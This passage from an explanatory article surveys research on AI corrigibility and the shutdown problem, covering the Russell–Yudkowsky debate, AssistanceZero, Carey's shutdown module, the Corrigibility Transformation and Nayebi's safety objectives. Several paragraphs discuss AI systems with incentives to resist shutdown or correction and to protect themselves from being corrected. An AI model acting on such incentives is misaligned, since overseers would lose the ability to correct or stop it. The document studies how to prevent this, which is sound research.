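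Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself a plan, so the robot should announce it and let the person refuse, unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless. Yudkowsky answers that a system stops learning when it expects no further evidence worth collecting, which may be long before it is certain. He adds that the system can foresee that point and protect itself now. The assistant with a penalty of 0.1 bits per question reaches this point after two answers.

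Russell's other reply is that a system can become certain of something badly wrong only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero. If the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes a reward function that achieves 99.9 per cent of the possible value, the person loses very little. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can yet write down a learning rule that gets that close to human values. He adds that even a perfect rule would produce a system that acts well but cannot be switched off, so if the rule contained a mistake, nobody could correct it.

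According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether the system can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. A system with a restricted set of hypotheses clearly can, and Russell's argument then depends on how close its best hypothesis is to the person's values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty gives a system a reason to preserve human correction, provided that the uncertainty is well founded and the system correctly models people as the source of its objective.

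### Broader hypothesis spaces

One response is to include so many candidates that at least one comes close to what the person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a game based on Minecraft. The assistant was not told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person had in mind, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. With a simulated builder, the assistant did about 27 per cent of the building, and the builder's own actions fell from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

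Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take about 1,329 bits. The assistant needs far less because its training on other houses taught it which structures are likely. It therefore relies on people wanting similar houses and on an accurate model of how people build. The reward also depends only on how close the structure is to the intended one, so even this large set of goals leaves out a player's preference for building the roof without help.

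Carey objects that nobody can compute with every possible value function, so a real system needs approximations, and these can contain errors too.

### Obedience that does not depend on learned values

Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down even if its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey expects such a system to be possible but does not construct one.

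*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by changing what the agent optimises. The agent scores each action by the reward it would eventually get if it rejected the shutdown signal, so possible shutdown does not lower an action's score. It also gets a bonus for accepting the signal. In a small grid, this agent accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs and reached its goal in the other 11. An agent that instead received a large reward for shutting down accepted in only 9 per cent. When the shutdown tiles were disabled, the transformed agent reached its goal every time, so the change did not stop it from doing its task.

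A system that always obeys loses the autonomy advantage, which was 1 point per order for the person who orders the wrong dish one time in ten. It would also obey the toddler in the car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a system to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. These could exclude the toddler's requests, but the system has to recognise the circumstances correctly.

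### Separate safety objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The total score is a weighted sum, with weights so unequal that success at the task can never make up for a breach of the safety objectives. For example, suppose waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, with a weight of 100, while the task scores between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1. Acting without approval then loses 200 points and can gain at most 20 on the task. The assistant will therefore wait for the person's approval even if it is certain that chicken soup is best.

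Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy under these weights always waits, but he also shows that a system can accept correction and still do harm on average. To guarantee that people benefit, he assumes that they stop the system whenever they expect its plan to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person who approves every plan without reading it.

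If the system has to learn the five objectives, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C is smaller when the safety objectives outweigh the rest by a wider margin. With C = 0.3 and both errors at 0.01, the limit is 1.5 per cent. But the model error here is the largest error in any possible situation, whereas tests can measure it only in the situations they include. The risk of misspecification therefore moves from the person's values to the safety objectives, which are fewer and perhaps easier to specify.

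The guarantee for several rounds is much narrower. We calculate from its conditions that it applies only if the system values a reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as the same reward now, so it excludes most long-term planning.

The assistant doesn't learn what it got wrong from any of these forms of obedience. If it has no feature for animal welfare, it can treat each cancellation of the soup as a mistake and propose the same soup again the next day.
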